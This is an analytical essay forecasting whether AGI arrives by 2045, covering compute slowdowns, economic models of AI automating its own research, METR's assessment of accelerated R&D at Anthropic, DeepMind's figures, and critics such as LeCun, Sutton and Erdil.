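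AI agents have also improved quickly at work inside companies, though from a lower level. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. So the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

None of this tests the main prediction, because compute growth hasn't slowed yet. The time-horizon record can't be used to predict a slowdown either. METR notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off. Predicting a slowdown therefore requires looking at the inputs.

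But if ability grows in proportion to compute, its growth should speed up only when compute growth does, and at Anthropic it seems to have sped up without faster compute growth. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

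The finding has weak points. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR ruled out only training compute, while Whitfill and colleagues' equation uses total research compute, including experiments. Even so, exact proportionality now looks doubtful, because METR attributes most of the current acceleration to help from AI, the input the model leaves out.

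Part of the speed-up since 2024 may be temporary. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so labs could increase it much faster than their total compute. Todd writes that it now uses more than half and can grow only in line with the total from here. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no sign of this slowdown yet.

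### Three paths from 2030 to 2045

If growth in AI spending falls to 3% a year in 2030, roughly the growth rate of the world economy, and compute per dollar keeps improving 1.5-fold a year, physical compute will grow 1.545-fold a year. This is very close to Todd's and Nesov's figures. Growth in effective compute will depend on whether improvement in methods also slows.

| Path after 2030 | Spending, per year | Compute per dollar, per year | Methods, per year | Effective compute, per year | Growth in effective compute, 2030–2045 |
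|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 2.5× | 1.5× | 3× | 11.25× | about 10¹⁶-fold |
| Only spending slows | 1.03× | 1.5× | 3× | 4.6× | about 10¹⁰-fold |
| Methods slow along with compute | 1.03× | 1.5× | 1.44× | 2.2× | about 10⁵-fold |

The 1.44 comes from Whitfill and colleagues' rule. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.545-fold a year is 33% of the present 3.75-fold. Under the rule, methods also improve at 33% of their old rate of 3-fold a year, and 3 to the power 0.33 is 1.44.

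By 2045 the two slower paths differ by a factor of about 60,000, entirely because of methods. The 10¹⁰ path is possible if researchers can keep finding better methods by thinking harder about the experiments they can already run. If finding and testing new ideas takes ever larger experiments, progress follows the 10⁵ path. It is hard to tell from the historical record which is right, because compute, research staff and the quality of methods have all grown together.

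Todd expects slower compute growth to slow progress in methods. He also thinks the labs will run short of people, because each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress takes an ever larger workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate it would employ 300 million people by 2045. If growth in compute and the research workforce both slow dramatically, he estimates that two years of progress would take five to seven years, and only AI systems that do research could fill a gap of that size.

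### Now or much later

These growth rates explain why Todd thinks AGI is more likely in the next few years than in any similar period afterwards. Suppose nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, and each further factor of ten is equally likely to be the one that suffices. Effective compute now grows slightly more than tenfold a year. On the slowest path, tenfold growth would take almost three years, so the chance of reaching AGI in any one year would fall by two-thirds. Effective compute would grow by 4.2 factors of ten in the four years to the end of 2030, but by only 5.2 in the next fifteen years.

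Todd gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. He gives 30% to a medium scenario, in which those effects arrive before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. He says these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. Still, someone who expects a slowdown around 2030 can also think AGI before 2045 is likely.

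The slowdown would also be gradual. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029. If spending stayed flat, companies would still add chips every year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could train new models on the compute they had. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because labs take time to make full use of new hardware.

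Even on the slowest path, effective compute would grow as much between 2030 and 2045 as it does in five years at the present pace. For comparison, ChatGPT did not exist five years ago. A fixed piece of AI work that cost $1 billion in 2030 would cost about $10,000 in 2045. With γ at 0.454, the time horizon would grow about 230-fold, so an AI that could do a week's work in 2030 could do more than four years' work by 2045. The time horizon estimate is the least certain of these, because diminishing returns would reduce it and it applies mainly to tasks with checkable answers.

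Including the faster growth before 2030, effective compute in 2045 would be about 2.5 billion times today's level. The slowdown alone would delay AGI past 2045 only if AGI required a larger increase than that.

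## The view that AI doing AI research will become the main driver

The slowest path to 2045 assumes that people will keep doing the research, so labs find better methods more slowly once they stop getting much more compute and can't hire fast enough. Some forecasters think AI systems will remove the hiring limit by doing the research themselves. A lab could then add researchers by running more copies of a model, and progress could continue or even speed up after spending and electricity supply had levelled off.

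Leading labs already use AI throughout their research, but experts disagree about whether this is a sign that full automation of AI research is coming or whether AI is just one more software tool. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes this disagreement and reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

People disagree partly because they define "recursive self-improvement" differently. In a summary of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper they wrote with seven other economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham note that some people use the term for any feedback from better models to better research. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth speed up, or for research that runs without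 people. The economists avoid the term in their models and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

### The feedback loop

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the loop with an equation of the same form as the one for compute slowdowns, except that total research effort, R, replaces compute for experiments:

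dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

As before, A is the efficiency of methods and β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find. θ is a constant. λ now describes how much extra effort of any kind helps, and it is at most 1 because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

Suppose AI becomes as good as a human researcher, and the lab's stock of chips stays the same. If methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Once these greatly outnumber the human staff, R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

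growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the loop sustains itself and the growth rate rises as A rises, because the extra researchers speed up progress more than the rising difficulty of new ideas slows it. If λ is smaller than β, each round of improvement is slower than the last.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on λ. If the first doubling of efficiency takes one year and β is 0.5, then without extra effort each doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the one before.

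| Who does the research | λ | Speed-up from extra researchers, per doubling | Time for each new doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed human staff | any | none | 41% longer | 75 years |
| AI | 0.3 | 1.23× | 15% longer | 20 years |
| AI | 0.5 | 1.41× | unchanged | 10 years |
| AI | 0.7 | 1.62× | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |

Most of the debate is about whether λ exceeds β, because growth explodes only if it does. But a loop below that threshold also matters for a forecast to 2045. With λ at 0.3, the loop steadily weakens but still produces a thousandfold improvement in 20 years, compared with 75 years for a fixed human staff.

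Nobody has measured λ and β well enough to say which row is closest to the truth. For experiment compute, Whitfill and colleagues took λ/β to be about 0.95. If AI researchers had the same effect, the loop would fall just short of sustaining itself, but a small error in the estimate would reverse that conclusion.

According to Whitfill and Cunningham, the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model raises the rate at which methods improve. They say an acceleration could fizzle out if labs run short of data, experiments, or compute for training or running models. The new abilities could also be specific to research and development and carry over poorly to other work, which would matter a great deal for AGI. They don't find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their own parameter estimates are very loose, and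 they call them a first draft.

### Whether AI researchers would run short of compute

The main objection to this view is that ideas need testing, which takes chips. A lab with a million AI researchers and no extra chips might produce a million proposals but be able to test only a few hundred. How much this matters depends on whether the AI researchers can make up for the shortage of experiments by thinking more, for example by choosing better experiments to run.

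Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a lab can do well with much more of one and no more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits the whole. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and labour L into research effort with the standard formula

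R = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

and γ is the weight on compute. Take a lab that gives the two equal weight, and let it acquire a hundred times as many researchers but no more compute. With σ at 2, its research effort rises about 30-fold. At exactly 1, where the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ), effort rises tenfold. With σ at 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and even an infinite number of researchers could do no more than double it.

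The condition for a self-sustaining loop therefore changes with σ. When σ is above 1, λ has to exceed β, as before. When σ is 1, the weight on labour reduces the benefit, so (1−γ)λ has to exceed β. When σ is below 1, the loop sustains itself only if β is negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because a fixed team of humans would then produce an explosion without any AI.

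### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over those years while salaries rose. The amount of compute each lab added per employee in response should indicate how easily compute and employees can replace each other. Their estimate was σ = 2.58, well into the range where a loop could sustain itself on fixed compute.

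The second version changes only the measure of compute. Researchers at a lab with large models may need to test ideas at close to full size, which keeps growing. This version therefore measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute used in its main training runs. The resulting estimate was σ = −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are worthless without extra experiments.

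The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell relative to salaries, while the price of a full-size experiment rose because frontier models grew so fast. Labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute over the same period. If compute is priced by the calculation, they seem to have used more of it in place of researchers because it became cheaper. But if it is priced by the experiment, they spent a larger share on it even as it became more expensive, so they probably can't replace experiments with more researchers.

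The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. They had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version because it automatically holds the number of frontier experiments constant. However, adding training compute to the calculation completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were right.

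Both estimates also describe human researchers, before AI did much of the work. Whitfill and Wu account for researchers learning about large models from small experiments, but they treat that skill as fixed. If AI were better than people at predicting full-scale results from small tests, the same chips could run a larger number of useful experiments, and the bottleneck would be less severe.

A lab can also loosen this constraint by limiting the size of its models. In the second version, the number of experiments falls only because training runs grow. If Anthropic's research compute grew while its training runs stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, as most did in 2026, the company could run more full-size experiments every year.

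### METR's findings at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the loop comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. Anthropic turned down a few of their data requests.

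Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and they wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Few people had predicted a speed-up this large. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one.

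The benchmark growth behind the judgement is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but this figure depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods. The figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the growth since, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

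The result is more surprising because METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If benchmark scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the rate at which they rise would require squaring the annual growth in effective compute, from 11.25-fold to about 127-fold. If physical compute still grew 3.75-fold a year, methods would have to improve 34-fold a year instead of threefold. Applying industry-wide averages to one company is crude, and scores can also rise because developers train on tasks that resemble the tests. Still, the calculation shows why METR's staff had thought a large acceleration unlikely without a remarkable increase in some other input.

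They think that input is AI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One of those causes may be the change in how labs train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that two separate trends best fit three of its four measures, with reasoning models jumping ahead of older models and then improving two to three times as fast. The fourth shows no acceleration. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning models, so slow growth in those early months could make the past year look more exceptional than it was. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration partly because Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow, and may have underestimated it partly because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

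### How AI helps, and how much

Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mostly from models assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as writing that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

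Individual researchers report much larger gains than the company as a whole has made. Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. If a 12-fold rise in researchers' output only doubles the pace of progress, then each doubling of output raises the pace by about 21%, which corresponds to a λ of 0.28 in the equation for the loop.

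That calculation probably underestimates the loop's strength. Only some of the staff had the best model, and people tend to overstate how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. If the true gain at Anthropic is much less than 12-fold, each unit of extra research effort has sped up progress by more than the calculation implies.

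Counts of computer code raise the same difficulty. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the gain is still large. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double each researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried. As an illustration, if code contributes a third of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code doubles the output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

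METR found no convincing evidence that methods, training compute, experiment compute or data would hold Anthropic back within the next 12 months. This bears directly on the dispute over σ, because a lab tightly limited by its experiments should have gained little from cheaper research labour. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study as more data arrived. Anthropic's compute was also still growing, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

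### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't check most of this. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material, which they largely did. Anthropic wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions match his own.

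An earlier disclosure gives some reason for caution about Anthropic's public figures. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the report, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that it had exceeded that level, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

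### Google DeepMind's figures

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on its newest model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research. AI had automated parts of the work, but people remained involved.

According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but staff handed over only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

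DeepMind also tracks its models on an index of 92 tests. Since 1 April 2026, the index has risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

The two companies' numbers differ less than their conclusions do. A 30% increase is at the low end of METR's range for Anthropic and close to METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. DeepMind's faster period covers about half a year, which is too short to reliably detect a moderate change. Its figures are about as consistent with a small acceleration as with none, but they don't support a doubling.

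Google's leaders have described the loop more confidently than the safety report does. In the same month, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to build their successors. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on self-improvement, wrote that the loop speeds up when a training team asks for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips. Such a team is substituting AI labour for compute, which is what σ measures.

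### When research might be automated

The best-known forecast built on this loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo leads. In it, AI automates coding and then research, and self-improvement leads to superintelligence in 2027. In December 2025, the group rebuilt its model and pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by several years, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

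Thomas Kwa simplified the rebuilt model to eight parameters in February 2026. His version predicts that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. The last few per cent of automation greatly affect how fast research can go. If people must still do 10% of every project at their old speed, the project can go at most ten times faster, however quick the AI is. If they must do only 1%, it can go at most a hundred times faster.

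Kwa's forecast predates METR's findings at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project had pushed its dates back because it expected AI to help less in the early stages, so evidence that AI has already doubled one lab's pace should move those dates earlier again. thezvi judges that METR's estimate puts Anthropic several months ahead of the original 2027 scenario. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

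People inside the labs give similar dates. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that full recursive self-improvement would begin in 3 to 12 months unless governments slowed it down. OpenAI is working toward an AI researcher by March 2028. Lab staff see evidence that outsiders can't, but their employers also benefit if people believe they are close. Extrapolations like Todd's assume that models will go from helping researchers to replacing them as quickly as they became useful helpers, but METR saw only the first signs of that change.

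Automating AI research would not by itself be AGI. Much of the work is programming with results that a computer can score, so a system that did it without human help might still be poor at jobs where nobody can define success. But it could work on that weakness continuously, and even Kwa's date leaves it 13 years to do so before 2045.

How much AI doing AI research would speed up progress on a flat budget depends on σ and λ. If spending levels off in 2030 and research is tightly limited by compute, extra AI researchers would add little, and effective compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year. If, with the same flat spending, AI made methods improve twice as fast as in the past (ninefold a year instead of threefold), effective compute would grow almost 14-fold a year, which is faster than today, when spending is still rising. By mid-2034, it would have grown as much as it would by 2045 in the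 slower case.

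## The view that more resources alone will not produce AGI

Faster research helps only if the labs are building the right kind of system. Some researchers think today's models lack abilities that more money, chips or data won't supply. Others expect the models to keep improving, but think replacing human work will take decades because it requires data and investment from the whole economy. A third group argues that businesses and institutions will adopt AI slowly, whatever it can do. Only the first argument, about missing abilities, could rule out AGI by 2045, though people often treat all three groups as AGI sceptics.

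### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award, is the best-known critic of large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He agrees that LLMs are useful and getting very good at writing code, but he said in an interview quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and raised $1.03 billion for his company AMI, which is building an alternative, so he has a large stake in being right.

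LeCun thinks LLMs do well at coding and mathematics because these consist of fairly predictable sequences of symbols, while most information in the real world is much less predictable. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he points out that no robot can do all the tasks a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere a person could, though a teenager learns to drive in hours.

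LeCun traces this to two defects, according to a Taiwanese news report, 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*. An LLM can't predict the consequences of its actions, as people do when they judge whether they have time to cross a road. It also can't plan by searching through possible actions and comparing their results. When it reasons step by step, he says, it only picks the words that sound most like a good plan. Many LLMs, when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, recommend walking because it is close, even though the car has to get there too.

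LeCun also compares the amount of data that models and children learn from. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the calculation. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20–30 trillion tokens, or up to 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through sight. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

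The calculation counts raw bytes, even though much of what a child sees does not change from one second to the next. People born blind become fully intelligent without visual data. The conclusion also applies only to text, and developers already train models on images and video. LeCun's stronger claim is that developers use the wrong method to learn from such data.

LeCun's alternative is a "world model", which predicts what will happen next in the physical world. Someone who pushes an open bottle of water knows that it may fall over, but not which way it will fall or how every reflection on it will change. His design, called JEPA, therefore predicts an abstract description of the next state instead of every pixel. A version from March 2026 with only 15 million parameters showed promising results, succeeding 96% of the time on a simple control task and planning up to 50 times faster than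 existing methods, but it is still far from a system that could do a job.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, puts more weight on learning from experience. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, the interviewer summarises his view as being that LLMs can't learn on the job, so AI will need a new architecture however far developers scale the present one. In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, Sutton himself also lists world models, planning and learning how to generalise among the things AI needs. He still called LLMs a dead end in a talk at UCLA in February 2026, according to AcademicJobs' *Richard S. Sutton*.

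In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) compare how children and AI models learn. Children switch between watching, trying things out and listening to instructions, and they choose what to learn from. Engineers make these choices for an AI model, in separate stages of training. Once the model is in use, it learns "essentially *nothing*". Dupoux and colleagues think it lacks three abilities found across the animal kingdom: choosing its own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well it is doing.

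### The survey of AI researchers

Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. According to Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI. The report listed long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory of past events among the weaknesses of current systems, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

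The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so few worked at the companies that build the largest models. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions on. Only about 55% answered those on reasoning, for example, so a result for one topic may represent far fewer than 475 people.

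The wording of the question is a bigger limitation than the sample. Someone who expects researchers to invent a new method in 2030 and reach AGI with it in 2035 should also answer "unlikely", so the answers can't show how many respondents doubted AGI by 2045. It is also unclear what now counts as "scaling up", since one respondent might call the recent shift toward reinforcement learning more of the same and another might call it a new approach.

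### What the proofs of 2026 count against

Later events have cast doubt on one of the survey's results. In the survey, 61.8% of respondents said that at least half of a system would have to consist of symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules of logic, to reach human-level reasoning. In 2026, language models wrote proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Besides the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes result, Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. They also mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. Symbolic programs checked many of these proofs, but language models did the harder work of finding them.

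The proofs also answer a concern listed by Dupoux and colleagues, that models can't get beyond existing human knowledge because they don't interact with an environment, since the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. Sutton could reply that reinforcement learning gives models the kind of experience he recommends. If so, labs are already adding some of what LLMs lacked.

LeCun's position is stronger because he says LLMs are suited to mathematics and code. But his claim that they can't plan is harder to defend now that they can prove famous conjectures and finish week-long software tasks. Genewein and colleagues also report that AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. If LLMs can do all this by choosing words that sound like a good plan, then whether they really plan matters less than LeCun suggests,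 at least for work on a computer.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about whether models can learn on the job. A mathematical problem is fully stated at the start and a computer can check the answer, whereas an employee spends months learning what clients want and which colleagues to ask. Models can keep notes and reread them, but in Epoch AI's trial even the best fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee.

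### Easy questions that models still get wrong

If models lack something basic, they should do badly on some tasks that people find easy. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

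The Google researchers kept only questions that were simple, needed no expertise and would make a model's failure look absurd. They tried each candidate question four times on each of five models from the first half of 2026, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They then grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants.

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
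| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved at least once in several attempts | 100% |
| Families solved consistently, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best models could solve every family, but not every time, which looks more like unreliability than a missing ability. Weaker models did far worse, and the lowest-scoring one solved under a fifth of the families consistently. The results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers selected questions that a model had already failed.

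In Humanity's First Exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. LeCun could fairly cite both results, since reasoning in words seems to do little for a model that has misread a picture. But his main claim is that models can't predict what will happen next, and counting mugs tests only whether they see what is there. Humanity's First Exam barely tests that claim, because only 4 of its 136 families cover common sense and basic physics.

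AI's visual weakness is also shrinking. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. If that progress continues, vision will probably stop being an obstacle long before 2045, which would leave learning on the job as the more likely missing ability.

### How long a missing ability could take to find

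Even if LeCun and Sutton are right, AGI is still possible by 2045 if someone finds the missing ability before then. Dupoux and colleagues come closest to predicting that nobody will, writing that "we are probably decades away" from systems that learn autonomously across a broad range of tasks. However, a system might do most cognitive tasks without learning as a child does, so AGI could arrive before autonomous learning of this kind.

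They expect a long wait because their own proposal requires so much simulation. They want an outer process, modelled on evolution, to design a learner, and an inner process in which the learner develops through its own experience. Each simulated lifetime gives the outer process only one data point, so it would need millions of lifetimes, each with millions of experiences, or at least a trillion experiences in total. The simulations would also have to be realistic and run faster than real time.

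More computing power would ease that problem, and even the slowest path to 2045 would supply vastly more of it. Sutton also objects only to the method that labs are scaling, not to scaling itself. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that make use of more computing power win in the long run.

In June, LeCun predicted that the need for a new approach would be obvious to everyone by early 2027, though he warned that a solution might take longer. Early 2027 is now weeks away, and the leading labs are still building on LLMs. The system LeCun has in mind would still use LLMs for language, code and mathematics, while a world model would handle physical reality.

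History gives some reason to think that the nineteen years to 2045 could be enough to find the idea AGI is missing. AlexNet appeared in 2012 and the transformer in 2017, both within the past nineteen years. Forecasts that treat AI's present limits as permanent have also done poorly. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected automation to depend on programmers planning for every contingency, and Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes how later methods overturned that expectation. But researchers have wanted machines that learn like children since Alan Turing proposed one in 1950, and they still don't have any. An AI that speeds up research would help most if many quick experiments can uncover the missing idea.

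### Automating the whole economy

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made a different case for long timelines in April 2025. He doesn't think LLMs are a dead end. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives his median estimate for the full automation of remote work as about 20 years, or around 2045, with around a 30% chance that it happens within ten. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize with him that year, has argued the case alongside him, but the estimates are Erdil's own.

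He starts from revenue because no benchmark measures how much of a remote worker's job AI can do. Employers around the world pay perhaps $20 trillion a year for work that people could do from home. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at its long-run percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annual revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, about $20 billion, and at that pace it would take centuries.

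Erdil expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles, so that each doubling takes 43% longer than the one before. Seven doublings would then take 26 years, compared with seven years at a steady rate of one a year. He points to the dotcom boom as a precedent, because internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but growth slowed tenfold after 2000.

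AI that speeds up its own development could prevent a slowdown. Erdil doubts that AI systems doing research in a data centre could achieve this alone, since they would run short of computing power for experiments and of data from the real world. In his view, these inputs would grow much faster only once AI had automated much of the economy and its owners had reinvested the output in chips and factories. He gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for a period within the next decade without much more compute.

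He expected no substantial acceleration before broad automation, so METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast is some evidence against his view, though a twofold speedup is far smaller than a tenfold one.

Erdil also thinks AI will lose much of its advantage in speed and cost on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated that they are only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks that require them to act. AI's rapid conversion of a large program from one programming language to another is consistent with this view, because it is a kind of translation, where he already allowed for a large advantage.

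Erdil therefore expects AI to overtake human work in economic importance only when AI systems have at least as much computing power as the world's human brains. He estimates that each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which makes the total about 8 × 10²⁴. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips together had 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024. If that grew 2.3-fold a year, the recent pace for the world's AI chips, it would match human brains in early 2034. If growth slowed to 1.55-fold after 2030, it would match them around the end of 2036. Erdil allows that ten times as much may be needed, which the slower path would reach in about 2042. These dates are very rough, because not all chips run finished models and nobody knows how efficiently the brain uses its operations, but even with the slowdown they fall before 2045.

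This argument is compatible with AGI by 2045. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is about 2045, and a system that does most cognitive tasks at human level should come before that. The effects on economic growth could come later still. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US growth above 5% a year is 2055 to 2060.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even very capable AI would change the world quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and their adoption. Adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Genewein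 and colleagues treat this view as one possible outcome. They describe an AGI whose effects are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

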